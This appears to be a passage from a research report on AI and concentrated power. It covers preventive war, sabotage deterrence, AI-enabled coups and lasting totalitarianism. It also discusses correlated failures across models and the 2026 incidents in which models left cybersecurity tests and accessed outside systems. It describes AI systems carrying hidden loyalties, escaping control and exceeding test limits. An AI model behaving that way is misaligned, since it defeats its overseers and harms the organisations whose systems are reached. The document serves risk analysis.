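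Nuclear weapons arrived just as power became concentrated in two states, so either could explain the peaceful second half of the twentieth century. Waltz credited the peace partly to second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. According to Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, the past five centuries averaged one great-power war per decade, but there has arguably been none since 1945, the longest such peace in that period. At a constant rate of one war per decade, the chance of 72 peaceful years would be below 0.1%. At the twentieth century's rate of three per hundred years, it would be about 12%. The long peace is therefore good evidence that the rate of great-power war fell at some point in the five centuries, but much weaker evidence that it fell in 1945.

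### Power and the division of benefits

Powell's model may explain why tests that look only at the distribution of power give conflicting results. Two states bargain over a territory, or any other disputed benefit. State A now has a share $q$ and would win a war with probability $p$. The winner of a war takes the whole territory, but fighting costs A $c_A$ and B $c_B$, so war is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. With costs of 0.1 each, the outcomes are as follows.

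| A's chance of winning | A's present share | War is worth to A | War is worth to B | Who would gain by fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Neither |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | A |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | Neither |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | B |

Peace and war are both possible whether two states are equally powerful or one dominates. The risk depends on the gap between a state's power and its share of the benefits. When the gap is smaller than the losses from fighting, neither state wants to use force. Once the gap exceeds those losses, the probability of war generally rises as it widens. If the states share the benefits equally, the risk is lowest at parity and rises as one state gets stronger. If one state already has 80% of the benefits, the risk first falls and then rises as that state moves from parity to dominance.

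A gap doesn't make war inevitable. When A's chance of winning is 0.8, both states would prefer any settlement that gave A between 0.7 and 0.9 to war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions. One reason rational states might still fail to reach it is that each has private information about its strength and resolve, and an incentive to misrepresent it. In Powell's model, A doesn't know how willing B is to fight and may demand too much.

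AI could make war more likely by making it harder for states to judge their relative strength. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had already compromised its systems. Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 1, each believes it has a 70% chance of winning a war over it, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting. Each then expects 0.6 from a war, and no division of the territory can give both that much.

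The gap between power and benefits could also open quickly. Borders, alliances and trade rules change through slow negotiation, whereas a major advance in AI might change the military balance within months. If A started level and its chance of winning rose by five percentage points a year, diplomats would have two years before the gap exceeded a cost of 0.1, but only two months if it rose by five points a month.

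### A promise that the stronger side can't make

States may also fail to reach a settlement because one of them can't commit to keeping it. A state that expects to become much stronger might sincerely offer to keep sharing the benefits equally, but its rival knows that it can demand more once it is stronger. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, attributes this problem to anarchy, the absence of any authority above states that can hold them to their promises.

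Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and that any later settlement will match the new balance of power. If B waits, it will have a share of $1 - p_2$. If B fights now, it expects $1 - p_1 - c_B$. Fighting now is better for B if

$$p_2 - p_1 > c_B.$$

If war would leave B worse off by 0.2, B would accept a shift from 0.5 to 0.6 but not a shift from 0.5 to 0.95. B would prefer a lasting equal split to either war or submission, but war happens because B can't rely on getting that split.

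Between nuclear powers, a full-scale war would cost far more than anything in dispute, so the condition could never hold. But a state might hope to keep an attack limited. In Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, the options include cyberattacks, conventional strikes on data centres and even tactical nuclear weapons. Let $s$ be the chance that such an attack prevents the shift in power, $r$ the chance that it escalates to full nuclear war, and $L$ the loss from that war, in units of everything in dispute. If we ignore its other costs, the attack is worthwhile when

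$$s\,(p_2 - p_1) > rL.$$

With $s$ at 0.5, a shift of 0.45 and a loss of 10, B would attack if it thought the risk of escalation was below 2.25%. With a shift of 0.1, that threshold would fall to 0.5%. A weapon that looks less likely to cause escalation could therefore make an attack more likely, even if the attacker has misjudged the risk.

The main question is whether a lead in AI would change who could win a war. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stops every incoming missile. Rendall and colleagues report Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such attempts and that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. If Fearon is right, a state could be years behind in AI and still retaliate. Its leaders would have much less reason to attack, unless they wrongly believed their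 deterrent was about to fail.

Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war before to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, but they give reasons to doubt that states would do so over AI. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Destroying a rival's AI programme may not be feasible. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed state for doing something that looks harmless. These doubts would weaken if the leader's AI systems were visibly improving themselves very quickly. The United States has risked nuclear war before, in the Cuban missile crisis, and Taiwan, which produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of war.

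### How a lead affects the chance of attack

Katzke and Futerman examine the argument that the United States should race to build superintelligence before China does. The argument assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this. But under the same assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack to stop it.

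According to Katzke and Futerman, the leader avoids a significant risk of war only if at least one of three conditions holds.

- Its rivals have not noticed what superintelligence would mean, in which case there is no race to win.
- It can hide its progress, which is unlikely given how much energy, equipment and staff the project would need.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race, which means that the race is close and leaves no time for caution.

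A long lead gives an AI developer room to slow down, but it may also raise the risk of war. A rival that is a few weeks behind may prefer to keep racing, while one that is two years behind and expects the leader to gain a decisive advantage may see an attack as its only chance. Once the leader has that advantage, an attack can no longer succeed. On these assumptions, the risk of preventive war is highest when the lead is long enough that the rival doesn't expect to catch up, but too short to protect the leader from attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about AI races in which the states that were behind regularly started direct military conflicts, though the behaviour of players in a game is weak evidence about governments.

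Securing AI models against theft has a similar drawback. A follower whose spies can steal the leader's models can keep up and has little reason to attack. Better security might remove this peaceful way for the follower to protect itself, and the follower may then turn to force.

Transparency can also either lower or raise the risk of war. Rivals who can see each other's progress are better able to agree on a pause, but they can also see when they are about to lose, which may give them a reason to attack first.

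### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that bids for sole control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centres. Each state would then see that such a bid was futile and hold back. If deterrence worked, the threat alone would prevent AI power from becoming concentrated in one state.

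The threat can be credible without being strong enough to deter. Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 1 and must spend 0.2 on the project. Sabotage carries a 1% risk of a nuclear war that would cost each side 10, so it has an expected cost of 0.1 to each. Even if it is sure that its rival will try sabotage, the state will build unless the sabotage has at least a 70% chance of succeeding. The rival stands to lose 0.45 if the project succeeds, so it will attempt sabotage if the chance of success is above about 22%. Between 22% and 70%, one state builds and the other attacks. (The numbers are invented, but a range of this kind appears whenever sabotage has to be more reliable to discourage the builder than to tempt the attacker.)

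The range also means that concentration within a country could affect war between countries. Katzke and Futerman observe that a heavily centralised and secure project would be more vulnerable to a single military attack. In the example, merging a country's projects at one site might raise the chance of successful sabotage from 15%, at which no rival would try it, to 50%, at which a rival would. At 80%, the state might not start the project at all.

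Critics doubt that the threat would work, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney in their 2025 response, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. If they couldn't, the attacker would have to choose between accepting defeat and bombing a nuclear power's territory. Deterrence would also require both sides to share an understanding of which projects would provoke an attack. Nobody has a precise test for when ordinary AI research becomes a bid for dominance, so a government might strike a project whose owner thought it was permissible.

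### Whether states could both hold back

Katzke and Futerman argue that states don't need to threaten each other, because each would prefer restraint if it could trust the other to refrain too. They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both refrain from building superintelligence and 1 if both build it. If only one builds it, that state gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state believes its rival will refrain with probability $t$, its expected payoff is $10t$ from refraining and $2t + (1-t)$ from building. Refraining is better whenever $t$ is above one ninth, or about 11%.

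That threshold depends on how much a state wants to dominate. Katzke and Futerman assume that states care mainly about their own survival. If building alone were worth 12 instead of 2, each state would build regardless of what it expected its rival to do, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Public statements about a state's aims can therefore affect the danger. They quote Amodei's 2024 call for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which Chinese and Russian leaders could reasonably take as a warning.

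Even a state that only wants to survive may build superintelligence if it distrusts its rival. In another of their examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It regards the two outcomes as equally bad, so it builds. The example leaves out war. If building also brought a 15% risk of an equally bad war, the total risk of building would be 23.5%, and the United States would do better to refrain. Even without any risk of war, it would do better to refrain if an inspection system lowered the 20% to 5%.

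Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about inspections because they expect a superintelligence project to be separate from the rest of the economy and easy to tell apart from civilian AI. States have verified agreements under such conditions before. They may be wrong about this, because companies now train their most capable models partly to sell them, often in the same data centres that serve ordinary customers. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI could help monitor agreements and might let states make commitments they couldn't later break. That would remove the cause of preventive war, but only if the technology arrived before the shift in power.

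Rendall and colleagues also judge that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China could prompt it to start racing.

### A peaceful monopoly may be dangerous to reach

The risk of war at a given balance of power differs from the risk of moving from one balance to another. Most of the historical tests compare the risk of war at different balances, and Powell's model holds the distribution of power fixed. Even if this work proved that war is unlikely when one state is far stronger than the others, it would not show that a state could safely try to become that strong.

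Suppose the hazard of war is 0.5% a year under parity and 0.05% a year under monopoly, but moving from parity to monopoly adds a one-time hazard of 0.2. Over twenty years, the probability of war is about 10% under parity and 19% if one state moves to monopoly. Over a century, it is 39% under parity and 22% with the move to monopoly. The two probabilities are equal at about 44 years. In this example, a government that compared only the yearly rates would choose monopoly, while one that cared only about the next decade would choose parity. An attempt at monopoly that stopped halfway might be worst of all, because the world would face much of the transition risk and then return to parity.

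An AI monopoly may not stay peaceful either. If the losing state still has nuclear weapons, it may put them on hair-trigger alert. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system, a precedent for automating the decision to launch, and suggest that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If a challenger later began to catch up, power transition theory would predict a second dangerous period, in which the dominant state would be tempted to strike first.

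The risk of war during the transition also depends on how AI development becomes concentrated. A state that pulls ahead alone gives its rivals a reason to attack. Some proposals would instead have the United States, China and others develop superintelligence in one international project. This would concentrate development just as much, but if every member kept a real share of control, none would have to fear another becoming strong enough to break its promises. The members would still have to verify that nobody was running a second project in secret, and a government that lost its share of control might again have a reason to fight.

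## Seizure of power by a small group

A government that developed advanced AI before every foreign rival could still lose power at home. If AI systems ran its army, police and ministries, whoever controlled those systems might take over the state with very little human help. Such a takeover is probably the most direct way for concentrated power over AI to raise existential risk. But most dictatorships would not be existential catastrophes, and a merger between developers doesn't always make a takeover more likely.

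### Why rulers have needed other people

Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, officials can leak or ignore an order, and workers can strike. Stead and Hobbs trace this leverage to people's labour, their market power, their role in the armed forces and the need for their cooperation in government. Large undertakings have always required many people to cooperate. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that it takes 1.5 million to run Amazon. Leaders of such organisations have to convince their staff that the work is at least acceptable, but a group whose AI systems could do the same work would not have to convince anyone.

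Armies have not always stopped small groups from seizing power. 80,000 Hours points to several cases in which a few battalions took over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene. Those plotters still had to guess how thousands of armed people would react, and an army of autonomous weapons under one command would remove that uncertainty. Mature democracies have almost never had coups, but their armies have always been made up of human soldiers.

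Governments also have a financial reason to look after their citizens, since healthy and contented people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies came to provide most of a government's revenue, that reason would largely disappear. Voters could still remove the government at an election, but they would have little to bargain with if somebody cancelled the election. (People could also lose this leverage gradually, without anyone seizing power.)

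Soldiers can check a seizure of power by refusing unlawful orders, and replacing them with AI doesn't have to remove that check. A developer could train military systems to refuse such orders, and the systems might do so more reliably than a frightened conscript. So it matters a great deal who chooses the instructions for these systems and who can inspect them.

### How AI could help a small group take over

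In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar identify three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to a few leaders, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful capabilities. In Forethought's note on a single western project, Hadshar and Davidson give reasons to expect each danger to worsen as the number of projects falls.

Open loyalty is the simplest case. A government might train its military AI systems to obey the head of state or another official instead of the law. That person could then order a coup and expect the systems to carry it out. Forethought expects any project building AGI to work closely with the US government, but the government has limited attention, and five projects would each get only a fraction of it. A sole project would have much closer ties to the government and more access to its other resources, and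 the two would be less independent of each other. An official who wanted personally loyal systems would also have only one developer to win over.

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would behave normally in everyday use while secretly serving a person or small group, such as company executives, officials or foreign agents. If developers used such a system to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and disloyal systems could eventually be running inside the army. Detecting a hidden loyalty requires experts who understand the technology but don't work for the people who built the system. Rival developers employ many such experts and have a commercial reason to expose one another, but if they merged, most of those experts would work for the same company.

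Exclusive access to the best AI models could make a group far better at planning, persuasion and cyberattacks than anyone who might resist it. 80,000 Hours suggests that a group with a large enough advantage might persuade others to cede power, hack into and take over their military systems, or secretly build an armed force. Competition discourages exclusive access, because a developer that keeps its best models to itself loses customers to one that doesn't. A project with no competitors could withhold its best models without losing customers, and journalists, courts and opposition parties would have to investigate it with weaker tools than its own.

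The evidence for all this is indirect, consisting of the history of human coups and a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do. 80,000 Hours concedes that the scenarios may sound far-fetched and hopes that militaries will demand proper safeguards before deploying autonomous systems, but competition or conflict between great powers could lead them to rush. Forethought similarly expects racing to raise the risk of coups, because defences against them take time and money to build. Having more developers could therefore increase the number of people able to expose a plot while leaving less time to build those defences.

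### Whether each merger makes a takeover more likely

The danger could rise abruptly when one actor becomes stronger than all the others combined. Suppose the strongest actor has a share $s$ of all AI power. The others can use only a fraction $f$ of theirs against it, because they distrust one another or react too late. If an attacker needs $a$ times the defenders' strength to win, the strongest actor can overpower the rest when

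$$s > af(1-s), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s > \frac{af}{1+af}.$$

If everyone else coordinates perfectly and defenders have no advantage, a group needs 50% of total strength to seize power. That threshold falls to 33% if the others can use only half of their strength. If an attacker needs three times the strength the defenders use, the threshold is 75% when the others coordinate perfectly and 60% when they use half of their strength.

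The effective number of actors is a poor guide to this danger. Two actors with 50% each have an effective number of 2.0, while shares of 55, 15, 15 and 15% give about 2.7. Power is more dispersed in the second case by this measure, but that is the only case in which one actor can outmatch all the others combined. A merger of two weaker actors would increase concentration, but it could make a takeover harder if it helped them work together.

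Even if several projects are comparable, the first to automate AI research could start a feedback loop, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and pull far ahead before its competitors automate theirs. Forethought thinks governments could make a decisive lead very unlikely with well-implemented rules that require the leader to accept outside oversight, sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and sell rival projects the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. However, selling weights would give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

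Each additional project is also one more place where a plot could begin. Suppose there are $n$ equally capable projects, and that each would add a hazard $h$ of a successful takeover if nobody stood in its way. Every rival independently has a probability $b$ of exposing or stopping an attempt. The total hazard is

$$H = nh(1-b)^{n-1}.$$

With $h$ at 0.05, an invented figure, the totals are as follows.

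| Number of projects | Hazard if each rival stops 30% of attempts | Hazard if each rival stops 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.070 | 0.040 |
| 3 | 0.074 | 0.024 |
| 5 | 0.060 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 0.0001 |

Adding a second AI project lowers the risk of a seizure of power only if each project would stop more than half of the other's attempts to seize it. If each project would stop 30% of any other project's attempts, the risk is highest with three projects and doesn't fall below that of a single project until there are seven.

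The model probably understates the danger of a single project, because it gives every project the same $h$. Forethought's arguments about hidden loyalties, access and ties to government are all reasons to expect a higher $h$ for a sole project. If its $h$ were 0.08 instead of 0.05, it would be more dangerous than any number of separate projects in the table. But rivals who use similar inspection tools will tend to miss the same plots, so a tenth project would add less protection than the formula implies.

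A group may also seize power because it fears that somebody else will, even if it would rather share it. Suppose it values sharing power at 1, ruling alone at 0.8, and either a failed coup or life under a rival's rule at 0. If its own attempt would succeed half of the time, the attempt is worth 0.4, so the group waits unless it thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to seize power. If AI raises the chance of success to 90%, the attempt is worth 0.72, and the group acts once that likelihood passes 28%. Its rival can make the same calculation, which gives each more reason to fear that the other will act.

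A group may seize power because it fears that a rival will do so first. This fear requires at least two groups, and it fades when there are so many that none has much chance of success. The risk of a pre-emptive takeover is therefore likely to be highest when a few groups each have a realistic chance. Removing all but one would end the fear, but it would also leave nobody to stop the remaining group.

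### When a dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe

A successful coup in one country would not be enough to cause an existential catastrophe. The resulting dictatorship would also have to control most of what matters for humanity's future and keep that control more or less permanently. According to 80,000 Hours, no country today earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1%.

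In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter in a book on global catastrophic risks, the economist Bryan Caplan describes totalitarian rule as an attempt to remake human nature, so that ordinary people with selfish concerns become willing servants of their rulers. Totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but Caplan argues that they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. A ruler who did not try to remake human nature might therefore be much less violent and still last. Even without such cruelty, a permanent regime could deprive humanity of most of its potential.

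In extracts from the chapter published on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether these regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party fell from power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives and began moving towards a market economy.

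Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime can outlive its founder only if the next leaders share his commitment. But as long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall dangerously far behind. What they learn tends to weaken their faith in the system. He concludes that the main technological danger is anything that helps solve the succession problem, and that the main political danger is movement towards world government, which would remove the freer countries.

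80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* describes foreign competition, internal resistance and succession as obstacles to lasting totalitarian rule, and explains how AI could remove all three. A state with much better AI might defeat or intimidate its rivals, then watch for any that were catching up. Surveillance and lie detection could expose a resistance movement before it became a threat. A dictator could also instruct an AI system to pursue his goals after his death, using many copies and error-correcting software to keep those goals from changing.

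AI could also weaken Caplan's dilemma by doing the research that keeps the state competitive. Rulers could then isolate their heirs from foreign ideas without the state falling behind. Human successors would still run the country, but they would know little about alternatives to the regime.

A dictator would find it hard to make his regime eternal. He would need an AI system that he could trust with the army and that would interpret his wishes correctly for centuries. If he misplaced that trust, the system might take power for itself. Better technology could also help the resistance, for example by making it easier to share information. However, succession can work for a few generations even without AI. North Korea's ruling family has held power for more than 76 years.

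The danger of world government is more contested. One reader of Caplan's extracts warned that if a world government ignored the limits on its power, its subjects would have nowhere to flee. Another replied that a would-be despot would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse for emergency powers. Both effects seem real, but the lack of escape matters more to whether a despotism would last, because even a ruler who had trouble justifying his powers might keep them if nobody outside could help his opponents.

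Caplan warned on Econlib (2008) that exaggerated fears of catastrophe could lead people to create a world government, which might be more dangerous than the original threats. 80,000 Hours agrees that this is a serious risk, but thinks the world may need international bodies with strong enforcement powers to prevent other catastrophes. It doesn't claim to know how to weigh these risks against each other.

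### How likely lasting totalitarianism is

80,000 Hours roughly estimates a 0.3% chance that a leader or group will achieve permanent rule in the next century. This multiplies a 25% chance that technology will make permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that some leader or group will then try to achieve it, and a 5% chance that the attempt will succeed.

The three numbers are judgements, and the result is very sensitive to them. If all three were 50%, the result would be 12.5%. The 5% is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects the rest of the world to resist, so the estimate depends on people taking the danger seriously when it arrives.

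Caplan gives a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 0.5% a century, close to the 80,000 Hours figure. The agreement means little, because the two estimates cover different events and Caplan describes his as guesswork. He made the estimate long before today's AI systems existed, and a risk that depends on new technology is unlikely to be spread evenly over a thousand years.

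His estimate depends heavily on whether power becomes concentrated in one country. He puts the probability at 0.1% if the number of independent countries doesn't fall during the next thousand years, and at 25% if it falls to one. If these were the only two possibilities, his overall estimate of 5% would imply roughly a 20% chance that the world ends up as a single country.

Some of the 25% comes from cases in which totalitarianism caused the unification, since a totalitarian state that conquered the world would reduce the number of countries to one. The 0.1% is low for a similar reason, since a world government can hardly emerge while the number of countries stays the same. The 250-fold gap between the two figures therefore doesn't measure the effect of unification. The gap would probably be smaller for a world that united peacefully, though Caplan gives no estimate for that case.

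### Divided authority within a single project

A central project need not be controlled by one person. If five firms each answered only to a chief executive, five people could misuse frontier AI on their own authority. A public project could instead require separate bodies to approve the training of a model, its release and any military use. If a takeover needed the consent of three bodies, and each independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance of all three agreeing would be 0.8%.

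Forethought lists other safeguards for such a project. Many companies could adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, so that the public wouldn't depend on the project's goodwill. The law could limit the project's integration with the government, require it to be open about its capabilities and risks, and forbid it to lobby politicians or invest in the media.

People can undo these arrangements more easily than they can remove a rival. A firm sells access to its models because it would lose money if it didn't, whereas a central project would do so only because of a policy that its leaders or the government might change. The 0.8% in the three-body example assumes that the bodies decide independently. If one faction appointed all their members, the chance of consent would rise to 20%. Forethought has seen no plan that it considers nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop a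 project from ignoring its checks once it became enormously powerful.

Checks on power can stop working even if nobody abolishes them. In the Project Fortress scenario from 80,000 Hours, the oversight council still meets and votes, but its AI systems come from one of the companies it oversees and secretly favour that company. These systems draft most proposals, evaluate the options and control what information reaches the other members. By 2035 the company's executives could seize the council outright, but they don't need to. An overseer would be harder to deceive if it could use equally capable AI from another developer, which is an argument for keeping at least one such developer.

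Rival firms are not a permanent safeguard either, because a government that can rewrite a project's charter may also be able to force competing firms to merge, or take over their data centres. This would take longer and attract more attention than replacing a few board members, so opponents would have a better chance to respond. Separate firms offer much less protection if they all depend on the same government for contracts and permits.

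Some designs fall between the two. Forethought suggests a central project that only trains and tests base models, and must share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could continue, but each would need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model. The second design leaves the rivals more independent, while the central body could still slow them all down at once.

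Forethought thinks, very tentatively, that centralising western AI development would probably do more harm than good because of the risks from concentrated power. It puts the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10%, and thinks that regulation could control much of the racing between western firms. Someone who rejected both assumptions could accept everything Forethought says about coups and still prefer a single project. Forethought expects the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement to matter much more than the choice between a single project and several.

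## Loss of control when there is one AI system or many

Dividing authority over an AI project protects people from one another but not from the AI, because a misaligned system may escape human control no matter who is officially in charge. Whether this risk is higher with one AI system or with many depends mainly on whether one misaligned system is enough to cause a global catastrophe, or one aligned system is enough to prevent it.

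### Whether one failure is enough

The distinction comes from the economics of public goods. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that a community sometimes gets only the smallest or the largest of its members' contributions, rather than their sum. It gets the smallest in a weakest-link problem, as when each person looks after one link of a chain, and the largest in a best-shot problem, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough.

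AI alignment is a weakest-link problem if a single misaligned system could defeat all the others, for instance by releasing a pathogen that nobody can stop. It is a best-shot problem if a single aligned system could protect everyone from the misaligned ones. Suppose five developers each build a system, and each system has a 10% chance of escaping control. If the failures are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one system escapes control and a 0.001% chance that all five do. With only one system, the risk is 10% in either case. Going from one system to five therefore roughly quadruples the risk in a weakest-link problem and nearly eliminates it in a best-shot problem.

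The failures may not be independent, because developers could all rely on the same flawed training method. Suppose each of the five systems still has a 10% chance of failing, but there is a 50% chance that they either all fail or all avoid failure, and a 50% chance that their failures are independent. The chance of at least one failure is then $0.5 \times 10\% + 0.5 \times 41\%$, or about 25%, and the chance that all five fail is about 5%. Both figures are closer to the 10% risk from a single system than they would be if the failures were fully independent. If the systems shared all of their risk, both would be 10%.

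There are also intermediate cases, such as one where the other systems could contain one rogue system but not two. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under each rule, first for independent failures and then for half-shared failures. A lone system has no others to contain it, so its failure is always enough to cause a catastrophe.

| Number of systems | One failure is enough | It takes two failures | All must fail |
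|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% | 10%, 10% |
| 2 | 19%, 14.5% | 1%, 5.5% | 1%, 5.5% |
| 3 | 27%, 19% | 2.8%, 6.4% | 0.1%, 5.05% |
| 5 | 41%, 25% | 8.1%, 9.1% | 0.001%, 5.0% |
| 10 | 65%, 38% | 26%, 18% | almost 0%, 5.0% |

If loss of control takes two failures, the risk is lowest with two systems and then rises, and with six it is already higher than with one. If all the systems must fail and they share half of their risk, adding a second system brings nearly all of the benefit, and adding more can never bring the risk below 5%. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves a similar limit for combining the answers of several language models. When every pair of models is equally correlated, adding models need not bring the error rate to zero.

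Which rule applies probably depends on the kind of attack and on how evenly matched the systems are. One rogue system may be enough to start a pandemic, but not to overpower four others with as much computing power each. If one system pulls far ahead, only its alignment matters, and neither of Hirshleifer's rules fits. Five equally reliable systems would then carry the same 10% risk as one. Armstrong and colleagues assume this kind of lead in their race model, where the winner alone determines whether there is a disaster.

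The rule also affects how hard people try. Hirshleifer showed that people neglect a public good less in weakest-link problems and more in best-shot ones, and the experiments that Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) report in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* strongly confirmed it. A developer who knows that one aligned system will save everyone may leave the work to somebody else. Suppose this raised each system's chance of failure from 10% to 40%. With independent failures, all five would still fail only 1% of the time. With half-shared failures they would all fail 20% of the time, twice as often as a single careful system. (Racing could reduce safety effort under either rule.)

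### How often different models fail together

Researchers have found that models from different makers make the same ordinary mistakes much more often than they would by chance, but nobody has measured how often alignment failures coincide.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. More accurate models made more similar errors, even after controlling for which company made them. Two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often, while an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy raised agreement by more than 5 points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that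 models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

More recent models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked language models to judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, all from different companies, were each right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The five-system example, in which half the risk is shared, has a correlation of 0.5, which is at least in line with these models' errors when they judge answers.

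To express the loss of information, Hossain and colleagues calculate how many independent judges a group of $n$ is worth when the average correlation is $\rho$:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}.$$

Six frontier judges with an average correlation of 0.44 are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones. Adding five weaker open-weight models raises that figure to 3.8, because strong and weak models rarely make the same errors, and raises the accuracy of a majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But the three frontier judges above reach 93.3% on their own, so the most independent group is not always the most accurate. Similarly, a weak AI overseer may not share a strong system's faults, but it may also be too weak to notice them.

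Knowing which companies made two models is a poor guide to how independent the models are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), a study of AI agents in financial markets, finds that two highly capable models from different companies are more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure independence more directly. They compressed the writing of 38 models in pairs, because texts that share patterns take less space when compressed together, and then compared the models' wrong answers on ten unrelated sets of questions. The pairs with the least similar writing still failed together more often than expected by chance, but the excess was about half as large as for the most similar pairs.

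Other results are more encouraging. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), the errors of Claude and Gemini had a correlation of only 0.12 over 62 tasks, although the correlation averaged 0.90 within a cluster of eight other models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), twelve models wrote programs for 224 problems, and different models failed together less often than copies of the same model did. Still, majority voting among different models achieved less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

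Some of the correlation might arise because certain questions are hard for all the judges. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how often the open-weight judges got each question wrong, and on their main set of questions the correlation between frontier judges hardly changed. It is uncertain how far these results apply to alignment, since a model can misjudge an essay without having dangerous goals. But if developers use similar data and methods to shape their systems' goals, there is no obvious reason for alignment failures to be more independent than the mistakes in these tests.

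### The test incidents of 2026

Systems can also fail together because of something outside the models. Between late July and mid-September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that their models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and gained access to outside systems. Irregular, an Israeli contractor, had run the tests for all four. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the disclosures to a single test scenario that had internet access by mistake, and reports that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations.

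Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, reads the episode as one supplier's problem rather than four laboratories losing control of four models. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, objected in an interview with The Record that a shared root cause does not make this a single incident. He has a point, because the supplier's mistake explains how the models reached real systems but not everything they did there. According to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, Google said its model stopped in all three of its cases, unlike some of the others. Still, the testers had told the models to attack a target in what was supposed to be a simulation, so the incidents are weak evidence of misaligned goals.

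Several other incidents that summer had different causes. In an internal OpenAI test, models exploited a previously unknown flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI went beyond its test because a list of permitted connections was too broad. EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* (2026) therefore argues against treating the disclosures as one repeated failure. OpenAI (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found 19 events beyond the intended limits of a test in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Two involved an OpenAI model, and the rest involved another laboratory's models. In one of the two, the OpenAI model used access that the other laboratory's agent had left open to the public.

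By this count, five developers had incidents with four separate causes, one of which affected four of the five developers. Nobody permanently lost control of a model, but the episode suggests that there can be fewer independent safeguards than developers. If every developer relies on the same testers, adding a second group of testers may improve safety more than adding a sixth developer.

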